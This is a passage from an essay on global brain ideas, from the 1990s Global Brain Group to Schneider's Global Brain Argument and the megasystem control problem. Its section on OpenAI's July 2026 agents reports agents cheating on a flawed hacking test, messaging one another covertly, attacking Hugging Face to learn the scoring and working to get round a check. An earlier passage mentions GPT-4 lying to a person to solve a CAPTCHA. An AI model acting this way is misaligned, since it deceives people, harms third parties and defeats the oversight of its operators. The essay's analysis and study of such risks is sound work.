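Goertzel concluded that a Web mind and a societal mind were not very different, but this doesn't follow even if each leads to the other. A mine can lead to a town, and a growing town can lead someone to open a mine, but either can outlast the other. Similarly, if everybody logged off for a week, a Web mind could keep running on its own computers. If the AI software failed but phones and email still worked, the Web mind would be gone, while a societal mind would only be slower.

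He had a reason to expect the Web mind to stay close to humanity, because its memory would consist of pages people had written. He compared it to Carl Jung's collective unconscious, a store of mental patterns that Jung believed all humans share. The Web mind would find such patterns in the pages, use them to create new links and pages, and so influence what people thought next. But it could know how people think without wanting what they want.

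### What became of Webmind

Goertzel expected the Web mind to arrive in perhaps five to twenty years, or roughly between 2003 and 2019. Intelligenesis, a company he had co-founded that was later renamed Webmind, was developing software to start it. At a workshop in 2001, he presented this software as the "cortex" of the global brain, according to abstracts published by the Global Brain Group. A companion system would spread its work over a vast number of computers.

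Another of his abstracts reports a simulation that he ran with Yuri Macklakov of Webmind and Vladimir Red'ko of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Programs evolved in a simplified internet, where they solved tasks to earn food. They could communicate in three ways, learn with neural networks and exchange information with friends, but they used none of these abilities. When food was plentiful, they did very well by mating 80% of the time and solving tasks the other 20%. When it was scarce, they combined this routine with random search. These were only first simulations, and they did not test the Webmind software. Still, they illustrate a difficulty for anyone who hopes that intelligence will evolve on the internet by itself, since competition favours whatever works and simple behaviour may work well enough.

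The company ran out of money after the dot-com crash and closed in 2001. Goertzel and some of his former colleagues started again with a system called Novamente, part of which later went into OpenCog, an open-source AI project. The company's closure for lack of money does not show that a Web mind is impossible, but the forecast was wrong about the date. By 2019, many AI systems had learned from what people wrote and clicked on, but they were separate products, mostly running in their owners' data centres, rather than one self-organising mind across the internet.

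### The FAQ's contrast with AI

In the FAQ, Heylighen says that AI aims to build an independently intelligent system, whereas global brain research tries to enhance the intelligence that people and groups already have. He calls this intelligence amplification, or IA. He adds that because IA starts from the knowledge already in documents and people's heads, it avoids the difficulty of getting enough knowledge into the machine, which had held AI back.

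By this description, Goertzel was doing AI. Yet in the same FAQ, Heylighen lists him among the first researchers to propose concrete methods for making the internet brain-like. Heylighen does warn that some people on the mailing list may disagree with his answers.

The contrast is weak where knowledge is concerned, since Goertzel's Web mind would also have started from what people had written. It is much sharper on control:

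| | Heylighen's global brain | Goertzel's Web mind | Russell's societal mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it made of? | People, computers and the links between them | AI software and the web's contents | Human society |
| Who controls it? | All the people in it | Its engineers and, increasingly, itself | Humanity as a self-steering whole |
| What if everyone logged off? | It would cease to exist | It could carry on | It would lose one means of communication |

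The difference matters most for safety. Heylighen argues that, from a global brain perspective, fears of AI replacing humanity seem groundless because control will always remain in human hands. This may reassure someone worried about his kind of global brain, but not someone worried about a largely autonomous Web mind. But elsewhere in the FAQ, he sees no obstacle in principle to giving the web's algorithms the ability to monitor and improve themselves, and warns that people would then have to make sure the algorithms did not develop in unwanted ways.

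### Would a global brain be sane?

Russell started a discussion on the mailing list about whether the superorganism would be sane or insane. He had no doubt that a global brain was developing, but he feared that it had turned malignant before it was fully born. He thought a self-centred, materialistic civilisation was growing like a cancer, at the expense of the body it depends on. He thought the remedy was for people to develop inwardly until their consciousness caught up with their technology.

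Stock thought Russell was too hard on people. As a biologist, he regarded selfishness and short-sightedness as natural, and he thought modern society was wonderful despite its problems. Turchin shared Russell's low opinion of human nature. In the scenario he called optimistic, human individualism would cause a disaster bad enough to force drastic change but not to destroy everyone. By then, Principia Cybernetica would have a philosophy ready for the survivors.

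Mayer-Kress thought that a global brain might solve the problem instead of inheriting it. He argued that the parts of a complex system start out self-centred, but when they communicate strongly enough, they begin to act together and find that they benefit. With a global brain, China would see that it was better off without mass car ownership, and Brazil that it was better off keeping its rainforest. He recognised that this might require detecting and suppressing violations of global rules, which partly answers the free-rider problem. He also rejected the comparison with cancer, because even an embryonic global brain would be a coherent structure.

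But people can act coherently and still do harm. Depositors who all rush to withdraw their savings act in close coordination and can ruin a sound bank. If Mayer-Kress meant that only a beneficial kind of coherence counts as a global brain, then a global brain is sane by definition, but Russell could still ask whether whatever is actually developing is sane.

Goertzel suggested that a global brain would be sane if its parts understood one another. Sanity would then be an engineering problem, since people and AI programs could repair faults as they appeared. He worried, however, that the most profitable Web mind might not be the sanest. His test also has a gap, because a cult whose members understand one another perfectly would pass it.

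Goertzel and Russell were partly talking about different things. Russell was worried about human society, which nobody can repair in the way engineers may be able to repair a Web mind's software.

Russell also revised his account of planetary consciousness during the discussion. He now thought the new level of evolution should not be called consciousness, because it would be as far beyond consciousness as human consciousness is beyond simple life. He therefore saw little point in asking whether it would have a self like ours. But if the new level is so unlike a mind, it is hard to see what calling it sane would mean.

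The sharpest objection came from outside the group, from Paulo Garrido, who argued on Principia Cybernetica's mailing list that society should be a tool for enlarging individuals' power and freedom. An organism has to restrict its parts, which in this case would be people, so he concluded that if human society was becoming an organism with a brain, we should probably kill it. Heylighen forwarded the message to the group. Garrido's argument applies even to a sane global brain, because he objected to what it would do to its members.

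### The parody in *Wired*

Earlier in 1996, *Wired* had published David Williams's "The Human Macro-organism as Fungus", an interview with an invented scientist called Dr Viermenhouk. The doctor claims that the superorganism already exists, with the internet as its nervous system. He compares the superorganism to a big, stupid fungus that can only eat and grow, and will die when the food runs out. He mocks Heylighen for wanting to plug people into a super-brain, and points out that people are already connected through language.

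The joke contains a reasonable argument. If language is enough to coordinate a society, as Spencer thought, then a superorganism does not need wires between brains. And a superorganism that already exists is not necessarily better than the people in it.

Heylighen took the article well, and Principia Cybernetica Web's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism* lists it as "an intelligent parody". Turchin was deeply annoyed. He thought the idea of direct links between brains truly outraged the author, as it would most people. Turchin had predicted such links himself and hoped they would join people in a shared awareness, which may explain why he found the article less funny than Heylighen did.

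### How far the members agreed

Despite these disputes, Goertzel was struck that the group had no serious disagreements. He wrote that everyone who had thought seriously about a global Web brain seemed to have reached much the same conclusions: the web would increasingly organise itself, its parts and the whole would become more intelligent, and people would be drawn into it in one way or another.

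The way the group chose its members could explain much of this agreement. Suppose 1,000 researchers have considered the idea and 950 think it is mistaken. Few people write papers about an idea they think is mistaken, so perhaps ten of the 50 supporters publish and none of the sceptics do. A mailing list for published authors would then have ten members who all accept the idea, though 95% of the researchers who considered it do not.

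The shared conclusions were also very general. "One way or another" covers both uploading one's mind and using a search engine. Goertzel's claim covered only most questions about the web's future intelligence, so it left room for disagreement about human nature.

By 2001, the disagreements were easier to see. From 3 to 5 July, the group held a workshop for up to 30 people at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The announcement, *From Intelligent Networks to the Global Brain* (2001), listed consensus on a general definition of "the Global Brain" among the workshop's goals.

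Bruce Edmonds of Manchester Metropolitan University argued that the internet as a whole could not become a global brain. Because there is only one internet, natural selection cannot give it a brain, although parts of it that compete and reproduce might evolve one. Nejad Kourki's objection to treating a global society as an individual is similar. Edmonds thought that efforts to design an intelligent internet would probably just produce a computer. His argument counts against both Goertzel and Heylighen, but only if intelligence has to evolve and cannot be designed, which Goertzel would have denied.

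Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin expected machines to become the largest nodes of the global brain. He reported that the average distance between two neurons stays at about 2.6 connections in mammals from mice to whales, because neurons in bigger brains have more connections each. People can know only about 200 others well. If 8.3 billion people had 200 random contacts each, they would be a little over four steps apart on average, and reducing this to 2.6 would take about 6,500 contacts each. Machines have no such limit. Hibbard wanted their designers to give them the goal of human happiness, and warned that companies and governments would be tempted to build selfish ones.

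Not everyone at Webmind shared Goertzel's emphasis. His colleague Stephan Bugaj expected the global brain to consist at first of people made more capable by technology, with smart machines coming later. His view is closer to Heylighen's intelligence amplification than to a separate Web mind.

The word "global" also caused some confusion. Judge, McLaren and colleagues (2001), in *Simulating a Global Brain*, separated three meanings. It can mean worldwide, as in a telephone network that reaches every country. It can mean unitary, as in a photograph of the whole Earth. Or it can mean integrative, as when a solution works for a whole system and not just one part. A network can be worldwide without being integrative. For example, fishing fleets all over the world can be in constant radio contact and still overfish the sea.

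The members also planned a much larger conference. In early 2001, the Principia Cybernetica Project's *PCP-news digest* proposed holding it in San Francisco at the end of that year, with Goertzel in charge. The workshop's announcement listed it for Silicon Valley in the summer of 2002 instead. Heylighen's history of the group mentions the workshop but not the conference.

### The Global Brain Institute

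The work gained a more formal base in 2012, when the Global Brain Institute was set up within the Center Leo Apostel (CLEA) at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, with Heylighen as director. The foundation of the technology investor Yuri Milner funded the institute with a donation that CLEA calls "substantial" without giving a figure.

The institute aimed to develop a theory of the global brain, build a mathematical model and simulation of it, follow developments in technology and society, and study their effects on matters such as education, democracy and peace. It based the simulations on its model of challenge propagation. In 2015, its researchers organised a conference in Vienna on the future information society.

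In an abstract on the institute's website, Heylighen predicted that within a few decades the global brain would grow towards a practical version of omniscience, omnipresence, omnipotence and omnibenevolence. He offered this prediction to counter gloomy forecasts, including those about superintelligent robots. Better networks could plausibly bring the first three closer, at least in a loose sense. They might not bring benevolence closer, because a system can have great knowledge and power without using them well, which was Russell's worry on the mailing list.

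Peters (2019), in *Wiring the global brain*, found the institute's theory attractive but incomplete, because it left out who owns the network. He followed the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig in dividing a communication system into content, code and physical infrastructure. Anyone may be free to write a web page while a few companies own the cables that carry it. Undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents, and Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon had been buying into them quickly. Peters concluded that whoever owns the cables will govern the internet. That goes too far, because owning a cable lets a company raise prices or cut a connection, but not decide which pages a search engine ranks first. Still, his point weakens Heylighen's claim that nobody controls the global brain, which is much truer of the web's content than of its code or cables.

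It is hard to tell how active the institute is now. Heylighen still described himself as its director on his home page, *Francis Heylighen* (2019). A later biography on CLEA's website, also titled *Francis Heylighen*, lists him as research director of CLEA and of its group on evolution, complexity and cognition, but does not mention the institute. CLEA's list of representative publications on the global brain ends in 2020. The institute may have been absorbed into the wider centre, though none of this proves that it has closed. Heylighen has continued to write about the global brain.

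### The historian's own place in the history

Much of what people know about this movement comes from Heylighen, who chaired the group, wrote the FAQ and directed the institute. His 2011 review is the standard history of the idea. In it, he criticizes three approaches and recommends a fourth, which he had helped to develop.

His position affects what he includes, though it doesn't make the history wrong. He knew most of the people involved, and he criticises his own circle for having ignored free riders. But although he describes Goertzel as a co-founder who was developing algorithms for an intelligent computer system at the global level, an AI running on the internet fits none of his three categories: society as an organism, a store of knowledge and a higher consciousness. Readers who rely on the classification could easily miss what Goertzel meant by a global brain.

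The definition also barely changed. The workshop was meant to seek consensus on one, but its announcement already opened with a definition, and Heylighen's review opened with almost the same words ten years later. The participants may have agreed to it, or they may have objected without changing it.

### Why a loose name was useful

The concept of a boundary object, which the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer introduced in 1989, may explain how people with such different aims stayed together. Star and Griesemer studied a zoology museum in California whose scientists depended on amateur collectors and trappers. All of them used the same specimens and maps, but for different purposes. These were boundary objects, flexible enough to suit each group and stable enough for everyone to recognise.

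Star and Griesemer's idea fits the global brain fairly well, though they were not writing about it and no member of the group seems to have made the comparison. Russell could read "global brain" as an awakened humanity, Goertzel as an artificial mind and Heylighen as a web that learns. All of them could accept the workshop's broad conditions, under which contributions had to concern systems of people and technology that had mind-like abilities, were spread over many components and had potentially global implications. Through the shared name, they gained a mailing list, a workshop and readers for one another's work. In 2014, long after Webmind had closed, a book that Goertzel co-edited included a chapter by Heylighen.

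The comparison is limited because a trapper and a zoologist who disagree about what a specimen is for can still look at the same animal, whereas Goertzel and Russell had no common object to examine. Their loose use of the term did little harm while they were exchanging ideas, but it makes forecasts hard to check. If someone in 1998 had predicted a global brain within ten years, Russell could have called the prediction correct in 2007, when he said the networks he had foreseen were now a reality, but someone waiting for Goertzel's Web mind would have called it wrong.

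## People as nodes in AI systems that span the internet

Goertzel expected people to consult his Web mind from outside, through their own computers. In Schneider's Global Brain Argument, people who connect to a worldwide AI system become parts of it. She presented the argument in lectures in Lisbon in June 2024 and finished the paper in January 2025. It appeared online in January 2026, in a journal issue dated November 2024.

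The argument has four premises:

1. Hyperintelligence: AI keeps getting smarter until at least one system is "hyperintelligent", a term that covers both superintelligence and something less.
2. Global brain: at least one hyperintelligent system has an integrated, worldwide presence on the internet, is a complex adaptive system, and includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines.
3. Nodes: people become two-way nodes in such a system by connecting to it.
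4. Link: if all of this holds, the connected people become part of a global brain.

The conclusion is that connected people become part of a global brain. Schneider thinks the hyperintelligence and nodes premises are already true. She can't tell whether the global brain premise is true yet, because such a system could have hidden capacities, but she expects it to hold within five to ten years (by about 2030 to 2035) if current trends continue. She doesn't separately defend the link premise, though it is the hardest of the four to defend.

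### Savant systems

Many writers on AI expect that AI will first match all human abilities and then quickly improve itself into a superintelligence. Schneider calls a system that matches a normal person "strict AGI", and thinks AI may skip that stage. A chatbot can write ten pages in seconds and draw on more books than anyone could read. To make it match a human, its designers would have to remove those abilities, which they have no reason to do.

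She calls such chatbots savant systems. They are general in that they work across many subjects and kinds of input, and they far outperform people at some tasks, but they have deficits that most adults don't. They make up facts, tell users what they want to hear, and repeat biases in their training data. Some have behaved erratically, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up a reporter's marriage in 2023. Because hyperintelligence includes savant systems, the hyperintelligence premise became true as soon as such chatbots existed.

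Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, agree with Schneider on this point and go further, denying that minds can be ranked on a single scale. Any overall score would depend on how much weight one gave to abilities such as playing chess or recognising a face in a crowd, and no choice of weights is uniquely correct. They call AI a "strange intelligence", a term that openly takes typical human thinking as its point of comparison. They also note that many autistic people object to the concept of savant syndrome, from which Schneider seems to have taken her own term.

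If they are right, "AI keeps getting smarter" should perhaps be reworded as "AI can achieve more kinds of goals in more kinds of situations". This weakens the argument only slightly, since it requires just one savant system. But the premise is so easy to satisfy that the conclusion becomes less dramatic, because belonging to a system whose most capable part is a chatbot that makes up court cases matters much less than belonging to a superintelligence.

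### Schneider's working definition

To a first approximation, Schneider defines a global brain as a hyperintelligent artificial system that meets five conditions:

1. It is a complex adaptive system.
2. It draws on a large amount of internet content, such as Wikipedia, news sites and social media.
3. It has many of the kinds of abilities that a human brain has, such as attention, memory, prediction and face recognition.
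4. It includes nodes, such as data centres, cameras, sensors and human users.
5. Either it makes decisions and pursues goals of its own, or an organisation controls it.

Schneider calls the system "leashed in" if an organisation controls it and it has no goals of its own. She calls it an autonomous global brain if it can act for itself without continuous human oversight, for example by attacking a network or getting round attempts to stop it. An autonomous system in this sense need not have free will, or even beliefs and desires. The two categories can overlap, since a company may control most of a system while some parts of it act independently.

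She expects global brains to grow out of the services of large technology companies. When an airline emails you a ticket, for example, your calendar may add the flight and your map app may show when to leave for the airport. A technology company profits from connecting its services, and the more varied they are, the more useful a general-purpose AI becomes for running them. Governments have a similar incentive to connect cameras, phone records and other sources of information about their citizens.

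This differs considerably from the older idea. Several global brains can exist at once, because "global" refers only to a system's reach, and a company or a state can own one. Schneider does not claim that a global brain would be conscious, nor does she expect people to upload their minds into it.

She describes the older idea as mostly utopian, and says its supporters did not anticipate the problems of aligning AI with human values. That is true of much of what they wrote, but Russell feared that the global brain might be insane, and in 2001 Hibbard warned the Global Brain Group that companies and governments would be tempted to build selfish machines.

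### How a person becomes a node

A node is anything that supplies information to the system or carries out a step in its processing. A camera that films a beach and receives nothing from the system is a one-way node, or u-node. A two-way node, or d-node, affects the system and responds to it. A phone is enough to make a person a d-node. Schneider thinks brain implants could also do this, but she doubts that healthy people will want the surgery any time soon.

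For example, someone pauses for a few seconds on an alarming video about crime. The software records the pause and shows another such video. After a month of this, the viewer may believe that crime is rising and pause more often. Schneider argues that social media companies profit from material that provokes strong emotions, because it keeps people watching, and that people remember such material vividly and reflect on it less. Chatbots that know their users well could exploit the same tendencies more precisely.

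Schneider worries that people who turn to chatbots for work, advice and company will lose some of their ability to think and decide for themselves, so gradually that they hardly notice. This danger doesn't depend on the rest of the argument, because a badly designed app can make people more fearful whether or not they are part of a brain.

In her account of emergence, she also describes "dissolvence", in which parts lose freedom when they form a whole. A cell in an animal can do fewer things than a free-living cell, but the animal processes information more efficiently. She suggests that a global brain might become more efficient in the same way.

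### Does a feedback loop make someone a part?

Suppose Ana turns her heating up when she is cold and down when she is too warm. She and the boiler affect each other, but nobody would call her part of the boiler.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that people often mistakenly infer that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. A nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is coupled to the muscle but isn't part of it. Adams and Aizawa were criticizing Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind hypothesis, which holds that a mind can include things outside the head. In Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. Clark's conditions for including the notebook are roughly that Otto always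 has it with him, can easily look things up in it and trusts its contents. Adams and Aizawa reply that depending on the notebook, however closely, doesn't make it part of Otto's memory.

Schneider discusses their objection when she asks whether a user's mind extends into the network. The objection applies just as well to the claim that the network extends to include the user.

She could answer with the same example of the nerve cell. The cell is not part of the muscle, but both are parts of the body. Similarly, an engineer could treat Ana, the boiler and the house as one system that keeps a room at a steady temperature. A person who watches videos may not be part of the recommendation software, but both may belong to something larger.

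That answer works only if the larger system is the global brain, and that system fits Schneider's definition less well than the software does. She defines a global brain as an artificial system, which an organisation may control. Alphabet can rewrite YouTube's recommendation software, but it can only influence the viewers. But her definition also lists human users among the nodes, so they are parts by definition. Once a global brain exists, the conclusion is therefore true, but only because of where she has drawn the boundary. Someone who drew it around the software could accept everything she reports about clicks, profits and persuasion and still deny that people are parts of the global brain.

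A better reason to include people would be that they do some of the system's work. Schneider mentions a case in which GPT-4 told a person that it was visually impaired and got them to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The person carried out a step that the AI needed, so it seems reasonable to call them part of the system that solved the puzzle, at least briefly. A viewer who skips a dull video also contributes a judgement, though a much smaller one, and someone who reads a weather forecast and takes an umbrella contributes almost nothing.

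A user can be part of the system even if the system would work without them. In the same way, a neuron is part of a brain even though the brain could lose it without any noticeable effect.

If supplying information and responding to signals were enough to make something part of a global brain, far too much would count. Some farmers fit their cows with collars that report each animal's position and play a warning sound when it nears an invisible boundary. Such a cow is a two-way node, and by that standard she would be part of a global brain if the collars were connected to one. Kirchhoff discusses a similar danger in the debate about extended minds, called "cognitive bloat", in *Extended cognition and constitution*. Schneider could accept the cow as a very minor part, but then we would learn little about what has happened to a person from knowing that they are part of a global brain.

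Adams and Aizawa want a theory of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that a cognitive process must involve meanings that don't depend on convention. A white flag means surrender because people agreed that it should, whereas a thought about a tree needs no such agreement. They think the evidence so far shows such processes occurring only inside brains. If so, the only thinking in a network of people and phones happens in each person's head, and "global brain" is a figure of speech.

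Clark points out that we also think with conventional symbols, as when someone pictures overlapping circles to work out which members of one group belong to another. Adams and Aizawa answer that circles on paper get their meaning from convention, but imagined ones may not. Clark defends the extended mind against them in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006). Adams and Aizawa also acknowledge that psychology has no established theory of what cognition is. Schneider doesn't need one, because she could define a network's intelligence by what it can do, but she would still have to explain why its users are parts of it.

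### Do connected people have extended minds?

Schneider distinguishes being a node from having an extended mind. She suspects that using a laptop does not extend a person's mind, since the laptop is too loosely connected to the brain. Implants could be different. Clark imagines a woman called Diva who loses the ability to do division after brain damage and regains it through a chip. If the chip does what the damaged tissue did, it is hard to deny that the chip is part of her thinking. Clark also observes that the device could be outside her head and communicate with her brain wirelessly, which Schneider finds plausible.

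A phone user can therefore be a node without having an extended mind. The reverse is also possible, since Diva's chip might not be connected to the internet.

*Why the extended mind is nothing special but is central* argues that if minds extend to tools in individual tasks, they also extend to other people in shared ones. For example, a driver and a passenger with a map might find their way as a pair. The paper distinguishes this from a group mind, so even a pair like this isn't a single thinker. And most users of a recommender system have no shared task, because each is separately looking for something to watch.

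### Would a search engine from 2015 have counted?

A useful definition must exclude something, and two older systems make good test cases because nobody thought of them as new forms of intelligent life. The table adds worldwide presence, which is part of the global brain premise but not one of the five conditions. Without it, a town council's chatbot might qualify.

| Requirement | Large search engine, 2015 | Card-payment network |
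|---|---|---|
| Complex adaptive system | Yes: users, website owners and ranking software adjusted to one another | Yes: fraudsters and fraud detection adjust to each other |
| Draws on internet content | Yes | No |
| Many brain-like abilities | Partly: memory and prediction, but little reasoning | Few |
| Includes nodes | Yes | Yes |
| Has its own goals or an organisation in control | Yes, a company controlled it | Yes, a company controls it |
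| Worldwide presence | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperintelligent | Doubtful | No |

The payment network clearly fails. The search engine comes close, and whether it passes depends mainly on whether it was hyperintelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list search engines such as Google among the usual examples of narrow AI, which can do little outside its intended use. That would exclude the search engine, but they also argue that there is no sharp break between narrow and general intelligence. A savant system needs more than superhuman skill and obvious deficits, since a pocket calculator has both. It must also have a fairly wide range of abilities, and Schneider does not specify how wide.

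By 2025, search engines had language models built in and were much stronger candidates. Nobody could name the day one of them became broad enough, just as nobody can name the day a child becomes tall. Vague terms are often usable, but they cause more trouble in a forecast, because two people who disagree in 2035 about whether a global brain has arrived may agree on everything that has been built and differ only about the word.

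The condition about goals and control would exclude some of what earlier writers welcomed as the beginnings of a global brain. The web as a whole has no owner, and if it also has no goals of its own, it isn't a global brain in Schneider's sense, however cleverly its users cooperate.

### Can anyone find the edges?

Schneider's "network identification problem" is that neither users nor specialists may be able to tell where one of these systems begins and ends. A single weather app might supply data to an advertising network, a delivery company's planning software and an intelligence agency. It would then be a node in three systems, whose operators might not know about one another. She also suspects that governments run "shadow megasystems" that secretly draw on the public ones.

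This also makes it harder for people to judge what they believe. If you can't tell which systems chose the articles you read, you can't easily find out how reliable those systems are.

The problem also affects her own forecast. Although the forecast has a deadline of 2035, no result would clearly refute it. If nobody has found a global brain by then, she could say that it is secret or that people have been looking for its boundaries in the wrong place.

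However, researchers can study a thing whose boundary is uncertain. Nobody can say exactly where Mont Blanc ends, but surveyors can measure its height. Researchers could look for the connections a global brain would need without knowing its full extent. They could change one service and check whether others respond.

Accidents sometimes reveal that services depend on a common part. In December 2020, a fault in Google's login system put Gmail, YouTube and Google Docs out of action together for about 45 minutes. This didn't show that the services solved problems together, since a power cut also stops a lamp and a fridge at the same time. Showing that would take evidence that information from one service changed what another did, and that the combination achieved something neither could achieve alone. An owner with full records could test for this, but outsiders mostly could not. A shadow megasystem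 would also have to be found before anyone could test it.

### The megasystem control problem

In 2023, Schneider and her co-author Kyle Kilian drew attention to a danger they call the megasystem control problem. It arises from interactions between AI systems, whereas the usual worry about controlling AI concerns a single system that becomes too clever for its makers. Organisations build AI services separately, often to compete with one another. Each may test its own product carefully, but the products then interact, and nobody has the authority or the information to control the result. Schneider compares testing one chatbot at a time to studying a single bird to understand a flock.

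Even simple programs can cause this problem. Suppose two booksellers let software set their prices. The first seller's program always sets its price 0.2% below the second's, and the second's always sets its price 27% above the first's. Each rule makes some sense by itself, but together they raise the price by about 27% a round, to more than ten times its starting level after ten rounds. In 2011, two sellers' programs drove a biology book on Amazon above $23 million in much this way, though neither seller wanted that price and neither program had malfunctioned.

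The booksellers could fix the problem as soon as they noticed it. Schneider worries about systems that act faster, affect more people and are harder to understand, such as chatbots that together spread false information during a war. Some of her evidence is less relevant than it looks. She cites an OpenAI experiment in which AI teams playing hide-and-seek learned to use objects in ways that surprised the researchers. But one developer had built all the players and put them in the same game, so the experiment did not involve separately built services.

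Later research supports her more directly, though only on a small scale. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli put language-model agents into groups of 24 to 200. They paired the agents at random and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and didn't know that it belonged to a group, yet the groups settled on shared names. They also came to favour certain names even when agents tested alone had no such preference. A developer who tested the agents only one at a time would have missed this group preference. The experiment is good evidence for weak emergence among AI agents, but agreeing on a name falls far short of pursuing a goal.

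Schneider's control problem requires only that separately built systems interact in harmful and unexpected ways. The systems don't have to be hyperintelligent, span the world or include people as parts, so the problem would remain even if every doubt about her definition were justified.

### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

A much larger case arose by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files within days. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.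 METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

The agents quickly divided up the work. When the agent that had started the main message board was running low on computing budget, it passed its findings to a newcomer that Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes as better resourced. The newcomer handed out hundreds of jobs, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of these jobs, and nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated with the newcomer. The agents also developed common signals for stopping or vetoing an action. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk but could inform the others. Together they reached results that METR thinks none could have reached alone.

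Within hours, the agents had worked out the answers that the test required, but they shared a mistaken belief that an automatic check would reject answers obtained in this way. They therefore put a great deal of effort into getting around a check that, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never put in place. More than a thousand agents combined their work without correcting the assumption that most of it depended on.

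The incident matches parts of Schneider's definition surprisingly well. The group organised itself and adapted, had a hub without being fully centralised, and pursued a goal that its owner had not set. This makes it much harder to dismiss autonomous collective behaviour among AI agents as science fiction. But the group was not a global brain, because it had no human users as nodes, ran mainly on one company's systems and lasted less than a week.

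It was also not a full example of the megasystem control problem, which Schneider describes as involving competing owners who cannot simply end each other's runs. The agents ran on several models, but OpenAI had made or was operating all of them, and activity fell sharply once many of the runs ended.

METR's investigation also shows what it takes to work out which agents belong to such a group. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, with access to the messages and to about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and they know that their data is missing a small fraction of the activity. They could still estimate how many agents took part and trace who had given work to whom, because one company held nearly all the records. If the agents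 had belonged to five companies, investigators would first have had to identify those companies and then get all five to cooperate.

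## Whether people and machines together outperform their parts

Together, OpenAI's agents reached results that probably none of them could have reached alone, yet they also wasted much of their effort on a shared mistake. Most senses of the global brain assume that a connected whole is more intelligent than its members, which can mean three different things:

1. The group does better than its average member.
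2. The group does better than its best member.
3. The group solves a problem that no member could solve alone.

Suppose Maya, Ben and Carl enter a quiz with ten questions. Alone, Maya would get 8 right, Ben 5 and Carl 2, an average of 5. For each of the first nine questions, at least one of them knows the answer. The tenth asks who was king when a certain symphony had its premiere. Ben knows the year of the premiere and Carl knows when each king reigned, so they can answer it only by talking to each other. The team could do any of the following:

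| Team's score | Better than the average member? | Better than the best member? | Solves what no member could? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, missing the tenth question | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6, missing the tenth question | Yes | No | No |
| 6, including the tenth question | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4, including the tenth question | No | No | Yes |

A team that scores higher than its best member also scores higher than its members' average, but it need not answer any question that no member could answer alone. In the last row, the team does answer such a question, yet it scores half of what Maya would have scored by herself.

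Beating the average member is sometimes guaranteed. When a group estimates a number by averaging its members' guesses, a piece of algebra called the diversity prediction theorem applies, which Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, explain as follows:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

The collective error is the squared distance between the average guess and the truth. An individual error is the squared distance between one guess and the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average. If a jar holds 1,000 beans and two people guess 1,000 and 1,200, their average guess is 1,100. The collective error is 10,000, the average individual error is 20,000, and the diversity is the difference between them, 10,000. Diversity is never negative, so by this measure the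 average guess is never worse than the members' guesses are on average. It can still be worse than one member's guess, as it is here, because the first person was exactly right.

When a group solves a problem that none of its members could solve alone, the result is impressive only in some cases. A thousand clerks can add up more figures in a day than any one of them can, but a single clerk could finish the same sum in about three years. Three years would not help Ben with the tenth question, because he cannot work out when the kings reigned just by thinking about it.

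### Programming the global brain

Bernstein, Klein and Malone (2012), in *Programming the Global Brain*, gave the term an engineering sense. They thought it would become increasingly useful to view all the people and computers on the planet as a kind of global brain, and asked how to program it. Wikipedia and Google's search engine showed that large networks of people and machines could work. Most other attempts failed or needed a long series of corrections, for reasons nobody understood well.

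People are harder to program than computers. They want a reason to take part, such as money or fun, and some will cheat. Their abilities vary, and a programmer knows only roughly who is good at what. Their mistakes also vary, whereas identical copies of a program tend to make the same ones. Bernstein and colleagues saw this variety as an advantage, because a system can give the same job to several people and compare their answers. If three people each read a smudged word correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

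They proposed to build a "social operating system". An ordinary operating system divides a computer's memory and processing time among its programs. The social version would also find people for tasks, agree contracts with them and pay them. Programmers would write for it in new languages that allowed different degrees of detail. They could specify a task as small as transcribing a single word, or give only an incomplete goal, such as finding a cheaper way to desalinate water, and leave people to work out the rest.

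Bernstein and colleagues also described patterns that such programs could follow. In an "idea ecology", people copy, vary and recombine one another's ideas, and the programmer decides how to choose among the results. In a supply chain, work passes from one person or machine to the next in a planned order. A game can get useful work out of people who are mainly playing, as Foldit does with puzzles about protein shapes.

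Many people program parts of this global brain, but no one owns it. The designer of a protein game sets its rules but has no power over the rest of the network, and Bernstein and colleagues expected programmers to cultivate groups more than command them. They warned that crowds can settle on a few solutions too early, split into hostile camps, or produce bubbles and crashes, so they did not assume that connecting people would make them cleverer. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which arrangements help, and Malone, a management researcher at MIT, contributed to two of the main attempts to measure this.

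### Do groups have a general intelligence?

People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the factor common to these performances general intelligence, or *g*. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested whether groups show the same pattern.

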